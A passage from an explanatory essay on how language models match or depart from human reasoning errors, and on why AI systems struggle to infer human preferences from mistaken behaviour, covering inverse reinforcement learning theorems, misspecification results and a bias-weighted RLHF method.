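That gap looks human, but some of the errors came from familiarity with famous puzzles. Models solved the classic versions almost perfectly, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles. In one variant of the Monty Hall problem, two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is secretly valuable. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens the door hiding the ordinary one.

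In this version, the contestant should stay. The host always reveals the ordinary sheep if the chosen door hides the valuable one, but only half the time if it hides the car, so the chosen door is twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car. Several models still recommended switching, apparently because they had learned the famous solution to the original puzzle, where switching is right. This is almost the opposite of the mistake people usually make on the original, which is to stay.

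Avena and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to the questions. A typical human wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11%, and the same answer with a fallacious argument lowered it by 7%. A wrong answer and explanation from another model lowered it by 34%. The models were evidently more vulnerable to each other's mistakes than to common human ones, though the models' explanations may have been more persuasive.

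Other tests examine whether models respond to situations the way people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some descriptions framed the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was framed as a treat.

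According to the theory of human choice that the researchers were testing, this happens because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. They checked for both changes by slightly varying the price and quality, using ten of the models with five kinds of description each. Only 26% of the 50 combinations showed both changes. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, about 25% would show both by chance. The models reproduced the choice without the pattern that is supposed to explain it. But no people answered these particular questions, so the comparison depends on the theory being right.

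Equations fitted to people's choices don't necessarily describe those of language models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor prospect theory described how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, chose between gambles with three outcomes. Some model errors may come from training rather than from human writing. Huang and colleagues found that three models picked the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give 37%.

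### Is the gap a sign of superior reasoning?

If models differ from people only because they reason better, the differences should be smallest where people reason well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *COGGYM*, which tested 50 models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. Many of the experiments use questions with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident. They measured fit by R², the squared correlation between the average answers of models and people, where 1 is a perfect match.

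| Material | Best model | One half of the participants against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The right-hand column corrects for the smaller size of each half. To check whether the gap came from errors in converting the experiments, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of them with 521 new participants. The new participants' answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

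Eleven of the 258 experiments had published accuracy figures. In these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs, so superior reasoning doesn't explain why it differed from them in these experiments. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that people do well. On the Linda problem, which most people get wrong, a more accurate model would imitate people less well.

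Wu and colleagues found that larger models matched people better. This is compatible with the Psych-201 findings, because their study didn't compare models before and after post-training. A large assistant can predict people better than a small one and still do worse than its own base model.

### Models' predictions of human rationality

An assistant doesn't need to make human errors if it can predict them. Liu and colleagues tested this with 9,831 problems from Peterson's collection of gambles, asking models including GPT-4o what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that has the higher expected value. For people's real choices, the correlation was only 0.48.

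The models do seem to overestimate human rationality, though part of this could be an effect of asking them to predict one person's choice. If 65% of people choose the better gamble, the best guess about any one person is that they will choose it too, so even a perfect model of people would appear to treat them as perfectly rational. But Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option, and the results were similar, with slightly lower correlations.

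With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with real choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but its typical error grew from 37 to 40 percentage points. Without reasoning, its answers sometimes ignored the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

These models are now old, and the finding needs repeating on current ones. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports a later study which found that AI systems also overestimate how strategically people think. Shapira and colleagues' one-round games are a partial exception, because people played closer to the textbook solution than the models predicted.

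People make a similar mistake about each other, tending to assume that others choose rationally. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed models which set of items someone had chosen and asked what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those people had made about the same 47 cases in earlier psychological research. A model's answers can therefore match people's beliefs about human behaviour while being wrong about the behaviour itself, and a judge in Turing's test might not notice because the judge holds the same beliefs.

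## Can an AI tell what people want from the mistakes they make?

To imitate the hurried shopper, an AI only has to predict that she will expect to pay £56. To pay her bills, it also has to work out that £56 was a mistake and that she wants to pay the correct price. An AI that acts on people's goals has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and there is a mathematical argument that it can't do this just by watching them, however long it watches.

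The problem can already arise with ordinary software. Suppose a manipulative advert gets people to buy something they have no use for. A program that treats every purchase as proof of what people want will show them more products like it.

### Policies, rewards and planners

Take a man called Sam, who says he wants to eat fruit in the evenings. He has both fruit and crisps in the kitchen, and every night he eats the crisps. Three terms are useful for describing him:

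- His policy is the complete rule for what he does in every situation. It covers eating crisps when he has both, and also what he would do if the crisps ran out.
- His reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much he wants it.
- His planner is the procedure that turns those wants into actions, with all his skill, forgetfulness and bias.

In symbols, the planner *p* takes the reward function *R* and produces the policy π:

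$$p(R) = \pi$$

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces it to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and compares it with a similar method that economists developed separately. Both methods usually assume a planner in advance, such as one that always finds the best option or a Boltzmann-rational one, which follows the softmax rule. Under either assumption, Sam's behaviour implies that he prefers crisps.

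Behaviour doesn't fully determine a person's reward function, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the person's choices nor their ranking of outcomes, so that ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity is much worse when the person may be irrational.

### Any behaviour fits any wish

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the observer already knows a person's entire policy, meaning how the person would act in every situation. No real observer knows that much, so if even this observer can't infer the person's preferences, collecting more data on behaviour won't help.

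Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. For instance, Sam might care only about celery but have a planner that makes him eat crisps whatever he wants. This explanation is silly, but it fits everything he does.

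An assistant that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee that it will be much help. Suppose it has to serve Sam either fruit or crisps, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If it serves crisps when they are worth −1 and fruit is worth 1, it loses 2 units compared with the better choice, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 unit, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the assistant does, its expected loss is at least half of the worst possible for some reward function.

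### Four explanations for eating crisps

Many of the planners that fit Sam's behaviour are absurd, but an AI can't rule them out from that behaviour alone. The table shows three of the absurd explanations and a sensible one. All four predict exactly the same behaviour but imply different kinds of help.

| Planner | Reward function | What would help Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the most rewarding action | 1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | Bringing him crisps |
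| Anti-greedy: takes the least rewarding action | −1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | Bringing him anything except crisps |
| Indifferent: does what Sam does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Short-sighted: gives later effects half their proper weight | Pleasure now plus health later | Putting fruit within reach and buying fewer crisps |

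Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. With the greedy planner, Sam never makes a mistake, so if he locks himself out of his house, he must have wanted to. With the anti-greedy planner, everything he does is a mistake, so an assistant that believed this would keep him away from crisps but would also try to stop him paying his rent.

Suppose crisps give Sam 5 units of pleasure now and do 4 units of harm to his health later, while fruit gives him 2 units of pleasure and does no harm. Fruit is better for him, because it is worth 2 units overall and the crisps are worth 1. But his short-sighted planner counts only half of the later harm, so the crisps look worth 3 units and he eats them.

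### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible one

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

By this measure, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. A program can generate Sam's policy from any planner and reward function that fit Sam's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs can't be much more complex than the policy either, because they consist of the policy plus a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else".

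Suppose the shortest program for Sam's policy is a million bits long, and converting between a policy and a pair takes at most 100 bits. Then any pair that fits the policy is at least 999,900 bits long, and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long.

Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposites. The short-sighted explanation can be reversed by changing the sign of every reward and having the planner choose the lowest total instead of the highest. Crisps then score −5 for pleasure and +4 for health, and fruit scores −2. With the health effect halved, crisps total −3, which is lower than −2, so the reversed planner also makes Sam eat crisps. With the health effect counted in full, crisps total −1, which is higher than fruit's −2. An assistant that accepted this explanation would therefore bring him crisps, because they now appear to be what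 he really wants. The reversed explanation needs a program of almost the same length, since "highest" has become "lowest" and a few signs have changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's planner would have to give the correct size of the effect for each product.

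People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a famous problem about gambles, and that some changed their minds after reading an argument. Anyone describing Sam's errors therefore has to make decisions that his behaviour doesn't settle, and writing them down makes the program longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions.

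### How strong is the argument?

The theorem that any behaviour fits any wish is hard to dispute, but the claim about simplicity has a gap. The proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length. Under the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so an explanation that is 20 bits shorter starts out about a million times more probable. In the million-bit example, the sensible explanation could be up to 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one, and Occam's razor would then overwhelmingly favour it. The conclusion therefore depends on the sensible explanation being longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture.

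Reviewers noticed a similar weakness before publication. In the peer reviews released by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the draft did not justify its assumption about complexity, and that the supposedly small constant in the proofs could be large. The reply on the first point convinced this reviewer, who raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without experimental evidence.

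The sensible explanation might also be the shortest. If Sam's brain really contains a set of wants and a flawed procedure for pursuing them, describing those two parts might be the most compact way to describe his behaviour. Physicists similarly divide the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws. Nobody thinks simplicity is useless in physics just because physicists could instead claim that the universe started empty and that its only law is a list of everything that ever happens.

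But the comparison is limited, because a physicist can change the starting conditions of an experiment and see whether the laws still hold. Nobody can run Sam without his biases to see what he eats unless they already know which parts of him are the biases. His brain may not even contain a separate set of wants. *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, a post defending the argument, accepts that most radically sceptical arguments don't matter in practice. It treats this one as an exception because an AI has to get human preferences right, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. The reversed explanation is the best support for this view, since it is almost as short as the sensible one even if the sensible one is the shortest.

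Another objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Sam's behaviour is a single character and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic steps, such as reversing a sign or applying a planner to a reward function, take little code. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but the restriction seems fair because the designer of the special language would have to know what Sam wants before writing it, and so would build the normative assumption into the language.

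Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much either. A measure that also counts running time might penalise the greedy planner, which has to check every possible action against what Sam would do, but not the indifferent planner, which takes no longer than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

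### What Sam says, regrets and thinks

Sam also says that he wants fruit, but this adds no evidence beyond his policy, which already covers speech because talking is something he does. The greedy explanation still fits if it gives a reward of 1 for saying "I want fruit" and another 1 for eating crisps.

The AI can treat Sam's words as evidence of what he wants only if it assumes that people usually report their wishes honestly and accurately. This normative assumption is reasonable, but it sometimes fails. For example, Sam may say he wants fruit because his doctor is listening.

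Regret works the same way. If Sam regrets the crisps every morning, most people would conclude that eating them was a mistake. But the regret could be the mistake, if by morning he has forgotten how much he enjoyed them. The AI has to assume that one of his judgements is more reliable than the other, perhaps because he makes it when he is calm and no crisps are in sight.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what brain data could add to behavioural evidence. Alice has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing as though he has them. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

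If Alice were a computer program, somebody could read her code and see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. How much the code revealed would depend on how well the reader understood what each variable stands for. Similarly, a brain scan could show activity in some region while Sam reaches for the crisps, but a researcher would still need a reason to call that activity a wish rather than a habit.

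In practice, observing more of Alice's behaviour would help show what she wants, for example how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that people who draw conclusions from such behaviour are already making many normative assumptions.

### Assumptions that people share

The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people judge what others want all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. An AI could therefore try to learn these assumptions from people, for example by studying which actions they call mistakes.

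Language models may already have learned many of them, since GPT-4o's inferences about what people like closely matched human ones in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But shared judgements can still be wrong. People are often blind to their own biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An AI that learned from one group's judgements would inherit that group's view of what is irrational.

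Researchers can also state an assumption and prove what follows from it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

In one model, the learner makes poor choices less and less often, so that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify the learner's best option from their latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values each option. Someone who always ends up watching thrillers might like them slightly or vastly more than comedies.

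In the other, the learner's estimates of what they like become accurate, but they keep choosing by the softmax rule, so their remaining mistakes carry information. With a sensitivity of 1, a person who values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies will choose them 73% of the time, and one who values them 2 units more, 88% of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the sensitivity can approximate the values from these frequencies. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes the more general point that an irrational person can reveal more about their wishes than a rational one, as long as the observer has the right model of their errors.

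### Christiano's "easy" problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without theorems. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible series of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

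Christiano's reason is that machine-learning researchers normally prefer whichever model predicts more accurately, but a perfect model of a person will only do what the person does, mistakes included. To do better than the person, an AI has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard, and improving its predictions doesn't help it tell them apart. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He expects a full description of how people fall short of their goals to be as hard to write as a full description of their behaviour.

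He also doubts that there is always an answer to find. Evolution shaped the brain to leave descendants, so the most principled answer to what the brain is trying to achieve might be reproduction, but Sam doesn't mean that when he says he wants fruit. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which a sensible explanation exists but the AI can't identify it from behaviour.

One reply is that an AI often doesn't need a complete account of what someone wants. Christiano agrees that simple models of error work in narrow areas such as driving. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers mostly know where they want to go, and a slightly slow route is a small mistake. Christiano doesn't expect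 the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences are much wider.

A reader of Christiano's post suggested that when it is unclear what someone wants, an AI could instead protect their ability to choose for themselves, even if they sometimes choose badly. It would leave both the fruit and the crisps in Sam's kitchen. The AI could also consider several explanations of Sam's behaviour and ask him when they would lead it to act differently. Both policies avoid the worst outcomes of acting on a reversed reward function without needing a complete theory of Sam's errors. However, the AI must recognise when it is unsure and assume that Sam's freedom and his answers matter.

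### What imitation avoids, and what it gives up

An AI that only imitates Sam does not have to work out what he wants. The four explanations in the table predict the same actions, so they all get the same negative log-likelihood, and the AI does not have to choose between them. It can predict that Sam will say he wants fruit and then eat crisps, and the AI does not need to determine whether his words or his actions reflect his real wish.

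The drawback is that it can't improve on his choices or tell whether a change would make people better off. A case from economics illustrates the second problem. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales are a poor guide to what would happen if it were lower. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then calculated the effects of other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more money and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

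A model that only copied past purchases could not have shown who would benefit. But the calculation relies on the assumption that drivers' choices reflect what they want. If Danes choose cars the way Sam chooses his evening snack, the calculation could predict sales correctly and still be wrong about who is better off.

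## How much harm does a wrong model of human error do?

An AI can't tell Sam's wishes from his mistakes by his behaviour alone, so to help him it has to assume a model of how he errs. That model will be at least slightly wrong, which researchers call misspecification. In theory, even a tiny error in the model can lead the AI to infer wishes unrelated to his real ones. In experiments, more accurate models have usually done less harm, but nearly all the people in those experiments were simulated.

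### Which mismatches do no harm?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mismatches the standard models can tolerate. In their set-up, an AI sees a person's complete policy and looks for a reward function that would produce it if the assumed model were right. The easier of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, while the stricter standard requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one does.

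The optimality model, which assumes that people always choose the best action, tolerates no mismatch by either standard. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates quite a lot by the easier standard. It still identifies the best policies if the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally, no matter how they divide their mistakes among the other actions.

Suppose someone watches a thriller on 50% of evenings, a comedy on 30% and a documentary on 20%. She likes documentaries more than comedies, but comedies come first in the menu. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that thrillers are her favourite, but will wrongly put comedies second. It will choose well for her while thrillers are available, but once they run out it will choose comedies over the documentaries she would prefer.

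By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about β, the person's sensitivity to differences in value. If the AI assumes that β is 1 when it is actually 2, it will infer differences in value that are twice as large as the real ones, but in the right order.

### Hidden loans

Neither model tolerates a wrong discount rate. At a rate of 0.95 per week, £1,000 next week is worth £950 today. Someone with this rate gains and loses nothing from a loan that pays her £950 today and costs her £1,000 next week. Her reward function could therefore include such loans, of any size, without changing anything she does. If γ is the discount rate and Φ is the amount she owes in each situation, the new reward function is:

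$$R_{\text{new}} = R + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next situation}) - \Phi(\text{current situation})$$

Suppose an AI infers a woman's reward function from her behaviour and assumes she discounts later money at a rate of 0.95. A loan that gives her £950 now for £1,000 repaid later would then be worth nothing to her, so the AI can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes it. But if her real rate is 0.94, the repayment counts for only £940 and the loan is worth £10 to her. A loan a thousand times larger would be worth £10,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. If the inferred reward function included that larger loan, applying the correct rate would make borrowing her main aim. However small the difference between the two rates, a large enough loan would have this effect.

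Wrong beliefs about the world cause the same problem with bets. A bet that wins £1,000 on heads and loses £1,000 on tails is worth nothing on average if the coin is fair, so behaviour can't reveal whether the reward function includes it. If the coin really lands heads 51% of the time, the bet is worth £20 on average, and a larger bet is worth more.

In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that an almost correct discount rate would give an almost correct result. A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that it need not. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are more or less unrelated. For any error in the discount rate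 or in the beliefs about the world, however small, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5. (The only exception for the discount rate is a world in which actions have no effect.)

They also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred wishes. If Sam chooses fruit 50.1% of the time, the softmax rule implies that he slightly prefers it. If a recording error turns this into 49.9%, he seems to prefer crisps. The reversal hardly matters if Sam is nearly indifferent. But he could also choose fruit 50.1% of the time if he strongly prefers it and chooses very erratically, and then the same error would be serious.

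These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how often an AI would go wrong in practice. For example, an AI that preferred modest reward functions might never infer a million-pound loan. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the problem, as long as the true one is still among them. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, which fits people's changes of mind better than a constant rate does.

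### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also starts with a disastrous example. In it, a person picks numbers between 0 and 1, usually near a secret favourite. If her favourite is close to 0, she also has a compulsion to pick numbers in one extremely narrow band, perhaps at 0.9.

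Suppose the band is a trillionth wide and the compulsion makes numbers inside it a billion times more likely. She will give in to it less than once in a thousand choices, so a model that leaves it out is almost perfect. But if the AI sees only one choice, and that choice is in the band, it will infer that her favourite is near 1. Hong and colleagues prove that a similar error is possible for any set of observations when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. They consider such errors unlikely in practice, because the person's oddity has to coincide exactly with the data the AI sees.

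They then prove that the error stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make the person less inclined to choose it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, must not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. In that case:

$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{mismatch}$$

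The mismatch is the extra log loss from predicting the person's behaviour with the assumed model instead of the correct one. *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If *c* is 2, a mismatch of 0.04 nats allows a typical error of up to 0.2. Halving that error to 0.1 requires cutting the mismatch to a quarter, or 0.01 nats.

The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest mismatch that a wrong discount rate can cause. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.94, the formula gives about 27 nats, whereas guessing evenly among the four actions scores only 1.39 nats.

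The two groups' theorems don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data point to a single reward function, which rules out hidden loans. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also point out that nobody has established how often the log-concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

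In their experiments, however, Hong and colleagues found no sudden failures. In every test, the AI's error shrank as its model came closer to the simulated person. In the first set of tests, simulated people crossed small grids containing lava, heading for either a goal of unknown value or a safer stopping point worth 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip, which happened on 30% of moves, and others cared too little about later rewards. In the second set, simulated players of the computer game Lunar Lander misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly, and the AI had to infer where they were trying to land.

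Only one of the tests used data from real people, ten volunteers who played Lunar Lander. The researchers trained a program to copy their combined play. The copy often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways, apparently because the players had misjudged gravity. As the researchers mixed more of the copied play into a model of a nearly perfect player, the inferred landing place became more accurate.

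This was an easy test, because each step moved the model straight towards an answer the researchers already had. Someone improving a model of a real person doesn't have that answer, so they might correct one error that had been cancelling out another, and make the inferences worse.

### The short-sighted walker

People's mistakes can also help an AI infer what they want, if it understands those mistakes. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied this in *Human irrationality*, using only simulated people. They could not have checked inferences about real people's wishes, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function.

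In one example, a person walks across a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole in it. She slips sideways on one move in five, and falling into the hole costs 10 points. One reward is worth 4 points but requires a detour round the hole, and a closer one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person takes the detour in both cases, so watching her reveals nothing about the near reward. A person who plans only five steps ahead heads for the near reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. An AI that knows how short-sighted she is can therefore infer the near reward's value from her route.

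The same walk misleads an AI that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational. To simplify, suppose there is no slipping, and the AI knows that the far reward is worth 4 but thinks the near one is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The near reward is really worth 1, and the person walks to it because she can't see as far as the other one. The table shows what the AI should conclude under each model, with a softmax sensitivity of 1.

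| Value of the near reward | Before watching | Knowing she is short-sighted | Assuming Boltzmann rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 (the truth) | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 52% |

An AI with the wrong model would have done better not to watch her at all, and watching her for longer makes its estimate worse. After three such walks, it would give the true value a probability of only 0.07% and be 85% sure that the two rewards were equal. It might then never suggest the detour, which would have earned her three more points.

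Chan and his co-authors ran the same kind of comparison in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They tried eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism and several forms of impatience. For seven of them, at least one strength of the irrationality made the person's wishes easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the AI knew the correct model. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged the AI's inferences far more than the irrationalities themselves did.

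A driving simulation gave a similar result. The AI had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had from how they merged into traffic. Treating all four as equally likely would score 1.39 nats, and lower scores are better. The AI scored 1.38 for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because they all drove in much the same way whatever they wanted. It scored 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, because those who most wanted speed revealed it by leaving the road to overtake.

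The assumed model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an AI that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did an AI that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are for particular simulated people, so they don't contradict the proof that a slightly wrong discount rate can be disastrous. But they suggest that a rough model of the right error is better than the default of assuming Boltzmann rationality.

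### Learning the errors from behaviour

A designer who doesn't know which errors people make could try to learn them from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by training a neural network to reproduce how simulated people plan, based on their behaviour on many similar tasks. The results were mixed, which they attributed to the network planning less reliably than an exact calculation. Learning how people plan could work better than assuming a wrong model of it, but *Human irrationality* describes the benefit as very limited.

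Hong and colleagues also concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge. This fits the argument that the same behaviour can be explained by more than one combination of wishes and errors. Tasks in which researchers already know what people want would be one source of such knowledge.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) instead assumes that the AI knows what the user wants and has to infer how fast the user forgets. The simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze. She has to find an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom of the T, remember it, and go to the arm with the same object.

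At every step, each of the simulated user's memories of seeing the object may vanish. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, one memory has a 13% chance of surviving four steps. If she has looked three times, the chance that at least one memory survives is 34%. She makes the best of whatever she remembers. The simulations produced recognisable habits. At a rate of 0.4, she looked at the object several times before leaving. At 0.7, she went back to check, and at 1, she guessed without looking.

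To infer the rate, the AI simulates what a user might remember at each of a range of candidate rates from 0 to 1. After each step, it gives more weight to the candidates that made the user's action likely. The error in its estimate had fallen by 90% by step 45 and averaged less than 0.01 after 100 steps.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind the user what she had seen, for a small penalty, or tell her where to go, for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users with a forgetting rate of 0.3 or less. It reminded moderately forgetful users more often and gave directions to those with a rate of 0.9 or more, who would have forgotten a reminder almost at once.

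The experiment doesn't test what happens when the model of memory is wrong, because the same forgetting rule produced both the users' behaviour and the AI's predictions. Real people may remember a striking object for longer or confuse it with one from an earlier maze. An AI that modelled only random forgetting would have to fit such behaviour with a forgetting rate that doesn't accurately describe anyone's memory.

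### Biased raters

Wrong assumptions about human error also affect the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. When training the reward model, they usually assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational about these scores, with the same β for every comparison.

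If most raters commit the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem, the reward model will give the wrong answer the higher score. Changing β for every comparison at once doesn't help, because it only stretches or shrinks the differences between scores.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore give each comparison its own β. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula for β is:

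$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - D)}}$$

Here *t* is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. Suppose *t* is 0.5, *k* is 10, and three of four raters get the Linda problem wrong. If the judge puts *D* at 0.9 for their choices and 0.1 for the correct one, β is 0.018 for each wrong choice and 0.982 for the correct one. At the start of training, each comparison affects the scores in proportion to its β. The three wrong choices have a combined weight of 0.054, so the correct choice outweighs them by about 18 to 1.

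Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They took a biased and an unbiased answer to each question and, without using real raters, marked the biased one as preferred in a set share of the comparisons. They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these comparisons. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

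| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers with a fixed β | Unbiased answers with an adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The researchers also tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 with three biased choices for each unbiased one, and none made a noticeable difference. The adjusted method did not significantly lower the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

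The benefit depended heavily on how accurately the judge identified the biased answer. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point. For some biases, the judge tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct this.

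Every question in the collection had an answer that its creators regarded as unbiased, but real raters often compare answers on matters such as tone, where there may be no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but argue that they do this only for errors that psychologists have long documented. But even a well-documented error can be hard to identify in a single choice. In the disease problem, for example, a rater who prefers to save 200 people for certain may be responding to the wording or may dislike risk.

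## Should an AI copy human errors at all?

A rater who prefers saving 200 people for certain to taking a gamble that might save more may be making a mistake. Whether a designer should train an AI to share that preference depends on what the AI is for. An AI investment adviser shouldn't panic in a crash, but a simulated investor used to test the adviser should be able to, because real investors sometimes panic.

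### Jordan's case against imitation

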